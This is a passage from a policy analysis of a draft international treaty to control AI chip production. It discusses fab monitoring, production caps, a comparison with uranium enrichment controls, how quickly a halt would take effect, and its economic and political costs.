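Koopmanschap and Barten combine similar measures into three controls: tracking every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, refusing by default any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the system, and halting fabs that inspectors can't track. They expect these controls to be enough today, partly because governments could stop production entirely if tracking failed. Their design relies heavily on the draft treaty, so it doesn't independently support the treaty. They also considered only whether the controls are technically possible, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles.

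Koopmanschap and Barten's paper also analyzes what happens as dangerous AI takes less compute to train. Chip tracking keeps working because inspectors follow each chip individually, but halting fabs becomes less reliable because a smaller and simpler secret fab could make enough chips to train such AI. They think nobody could hide a fab capable of making frontier AI chips today, and that small secret data centers would become a serious problem well before secret fabs did.

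### How many factories would they have to monitor?

Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that fewer than 20 facilities made the world's most advanced AI chips. They rated fab inspections as highly feasible within a year, assuming political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. They have low confidence in most of their ratings.

The number of plants that inspectors would have to cover is rising. TSMC used to build four or five fabs at a time but now has nearly 20 under construction, according to Cailian Press's *台积电历史性扩张* (2026). These include packaging plants and would bring the total to just under 40 if none of the original facilities closed. Some of TSMC's longer-term plans would add more. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs in $100 billion* (2026) covers the latest expansion in Arizona, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more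 advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) reports more packaging plants in southern Taiwan. Inspectors would also have to cover memory plants, which the original estimate left out, and new fabs owned by Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and Chinese companies.

Monitoring even 100 chip plants would be manageable. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Many chip plants also share a campus, so one team could monitor several.

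The growing output of each plant would cause more trouble. At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, annual production of AI compute would be 6.25 times as large after two years. If the number of plants doubled over the same period, the average plant would make about three times as much compute. A plant that lost track of 1% of its chips would then lose track of about three times as much compute as before.

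Building fabs in more countries also means that more governments have to admit inspectors. The most difficult case may still be Taiwan, which has hosted advanced fabs for years. China doesn't recognize Taiwan's government, so a treaty led by the United States and China would need a way to inspect fabs there without settling Taiwan's status.

### Why a fab may matter more than its chips

Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking machines than about AI chips because the chips typically last only a few years, while a fab can keep making new ones. They especially worry that a country might join the agreement, build up its own AI chip industry, and then leave.

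Suppose one country has imported five million AI chips but has no fabs, while another has one million chips and can make a million more each year. Every chip lasts five years. If both countries leave the agreement and lose access to imports, then after five years the first will have no working chips. The second will have five million and can maintain that number as long as its fabs keep running.

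To prevent this, the draft would let the Executive Council limit the world's annual production of AI chips to what is needed to replace old ones and expand modestly. If chips last five years, an average of 20% of the stock must be replaced each year. About 62% of the AI compute that existed in mid-2026 was less than a year old, so a cap that allowed only replacement would cut annual production by about two-thirds. The draft also restricts research on better AI chips and better ways to make them. Otherwise, chipmakers could stay within a cap on the number of chips and still increase total compute.

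A cap on AI chips wouldn't limit the ability to make them. AI chips take only a small share of the world's advanced logic wafers. A country with fabs for phone processors could comply with the cap for years, then leave the agreement and switch those fabs to AI chips. A limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging capacity would be more effective, because AI chips use most of both. It would still be incomplete, because memory makers can convert ordinary memory lines to HBM.

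Leaving the agreement would also be less attractive for a country that had only part of the supply chain. Other members could cut off the spare parts and materials its fabs need, as well as memory, without which logic dies are of little use for frontier AI. The risk of withdrawal is greatest for a country that can make everything itself. China, which would be a leader of the agreement, is working hardest to achieve this.

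### The comparison with uranium

Governments negotiating nuclear agreements face a similar choice between controlling a material and controlling the machines that make it. Centrifuges enrich uranium to the level needed for reactor fuel and, if they keep running, to the level needed for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran therefore limited the number of centrifuges as well as the stock of enriched uranium. With fewer centrifuges, Iran would have needed longer to make enough material for a bomb if it abandoned the deal, giving other governments more time to respond.

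Fabs are in some ways easier to control than centrifuges. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain, but nobody has built a leading-edge fab in secret, and only one company sells the EUV machines that such a fab needs. Chips wear out, while enriched uranium remains usable for far longer than any treaty is likely to last. Production capacity therefore matters more to a country's long-term supply of AI chips than to its long-term supply of enriched uranium.

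Other differences make chips harder to control than uranium. Uranium has a distinctive physical signature, but Scher and Thiergart point out that a stolen AI chip looks much like any other computer equipment from a distance. Inspectors can measure how highly a country has enriched its uranium, and reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a typical bomb, but an AI chip used to run a chatbot can train a model without any physical change. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes, while algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model.

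The most important difference may be that a country has to train a dangerous model only once and can then copy it as often as it likes. If the country already had enough chips for that training run when it left the agreement, its ability to make more would matter much less. The case for controlling fabs is strongest when training a dangerous model would take far more compute than any country could quickly gather.

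### How quickly would a halt take effect?

If governments banned new AI chips, the world's stock of AI compute would stop growing almost immediately, apart from the addition of chips already in warehouses or on their way to customers. If the stock would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold in a year, then after a year of the ban it would be about 38% (1/2.6) of what it would have been. But the existing stock would shrink very slowly at first, because most of the chips are new.

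Suppose the stock has been growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and every chip lasts exactly *L* years. The share still working *t* years after production stops is:

share = (1 − 2.6^−(*L* − *t*)) ÷ (1 − 2.6^−*L*)

| Years after production stops | Still working, if chips last three years | Still working, if chips last five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 65% | 95% |
| 3 | 0% | 86% |
| 4 | 0% | 62% |
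| 5 | 0% | 0% |

Real chips wouldn't all fail at the same age, so the decline would be smoother than this. It would probably also start later than the usual lifetime of a chip suggests. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones do the same job with less electricity. During a ban there would be no newer chips, so owners would keep their old ones running and repair them with parts from broken ones. The 2026 shortage had a similar effect on the market for old H100s.

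In its first few years, a ban on production would do little by itself to prevent dangerous training. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At 30% efficiency, these could perform 10^26 operations in less than five hours. No developer has close to all of them, but a small fraction is enough for a frontier training run. Governments would still have to find and monitor existing chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

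A halt is more useful if it lasts a decade or more, or if governments also destroy existing chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that, if the world dismantled both its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild what it needed to develop superintelligence. That would give other governments plenty of time to notice and intervene. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips and monitor them, because they doubt that the extra time clearly justifies what would be lost.

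### The costs of limiting production

Limiting chip production would be very costly. CNAS found that AI companies consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the main limit on their expansion, so a production cap would restrict their growth. Under a complete ban, Nvidia would have no new AI chips to sell, and many of TSMC's new fabs would lose their main source of demand. Hospitals, schools and businesses that use AI would have to share a fixed amount of compute even as demand grew.

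The effects of an AI chip ban on phones and cars depend on how governments apply it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that vehicles and industrial equipment rely on older production processes, so many of their chips come from fabs that the ban wouldn't touch. Phones are more exposed because their chips use the same advanced processes as AI chips. Closing TSMC's advanced fabs altogether would be disastrous for phone makers and for TSMC, which earned 74% of its 2025 wafer revenue from processes of 7 nm and below.

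If a ban stopped fabs from making AI chips but let them keep making other chips, phone buyers might even benefit. AI demand has made memory scarce and expensive for phone makers, and the ban would free memory and wafers for other products. Chips for self-driving cars would be harder to classify. Tesla's AI5 does AI calculations but isn't meant for training chatbots, and the draft treaty is not supposed to affect self-driving cars.

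A ban could also encourage countries to stay outside the agreement. Any country still making AI chips would have the world's only new supply and could charge very high prices. Members could refuse to sell it chipmaking machines, but that would be less effective against a country that made its own. The draft treaty tries to attract members by letting them make and own chips under supervision. A complete ban would remove that benefit, so governments would have less reason to join and, if fabs ever became small enough to hide, more reason to hide one.

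Many governments are paying or pressing companies to build more fabs. Japan is funding Rapidus, and the United States is using its trade deal with Taiwan to attract investment. These governments want jobs, security against a blockade of Taiwan, and a larger share of the AI industry, none of which they would give up easily. But public money could make monitoring easier. A government that pays for part of a fab can require the owner to record every AI die and admit inspectors, and these conditions are much easier to set before the fab opens.

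### How much support is there?

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would hurt industry and financial markets and require the United States to give up its lead in AI. But they argue that many experts see roughly a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, and that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk. They also expect monitoring to have small side effects, because inspectors can tell AI chips from phone chips, and they would let chip production continue as long as inspectors could track the chips. The extinction argument is strong for readers who accept the 10% figure and think the agreement would greatly reduce the risk, but it won't persuade those who think the risk is tiny or expect a rival to cheat successfully.

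They say that governments don't yet have the will for such an agreement, and that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as support grows. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Some signatories might still oppose limits on chip factories, because such limits would affect far more than superintelligence.

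Only the mildest proposals have real political support. Members of Congress want tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, mainly to hold back China, and the defense bill of December 2026 would press allies to adopt them too. There is no comparable effort to limit production in friendly countries, and TSMC, the largest producer, does not want to slow down. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in October that the company didn't intend to leave business to others and wanted every opportunity it could get, according to 张.
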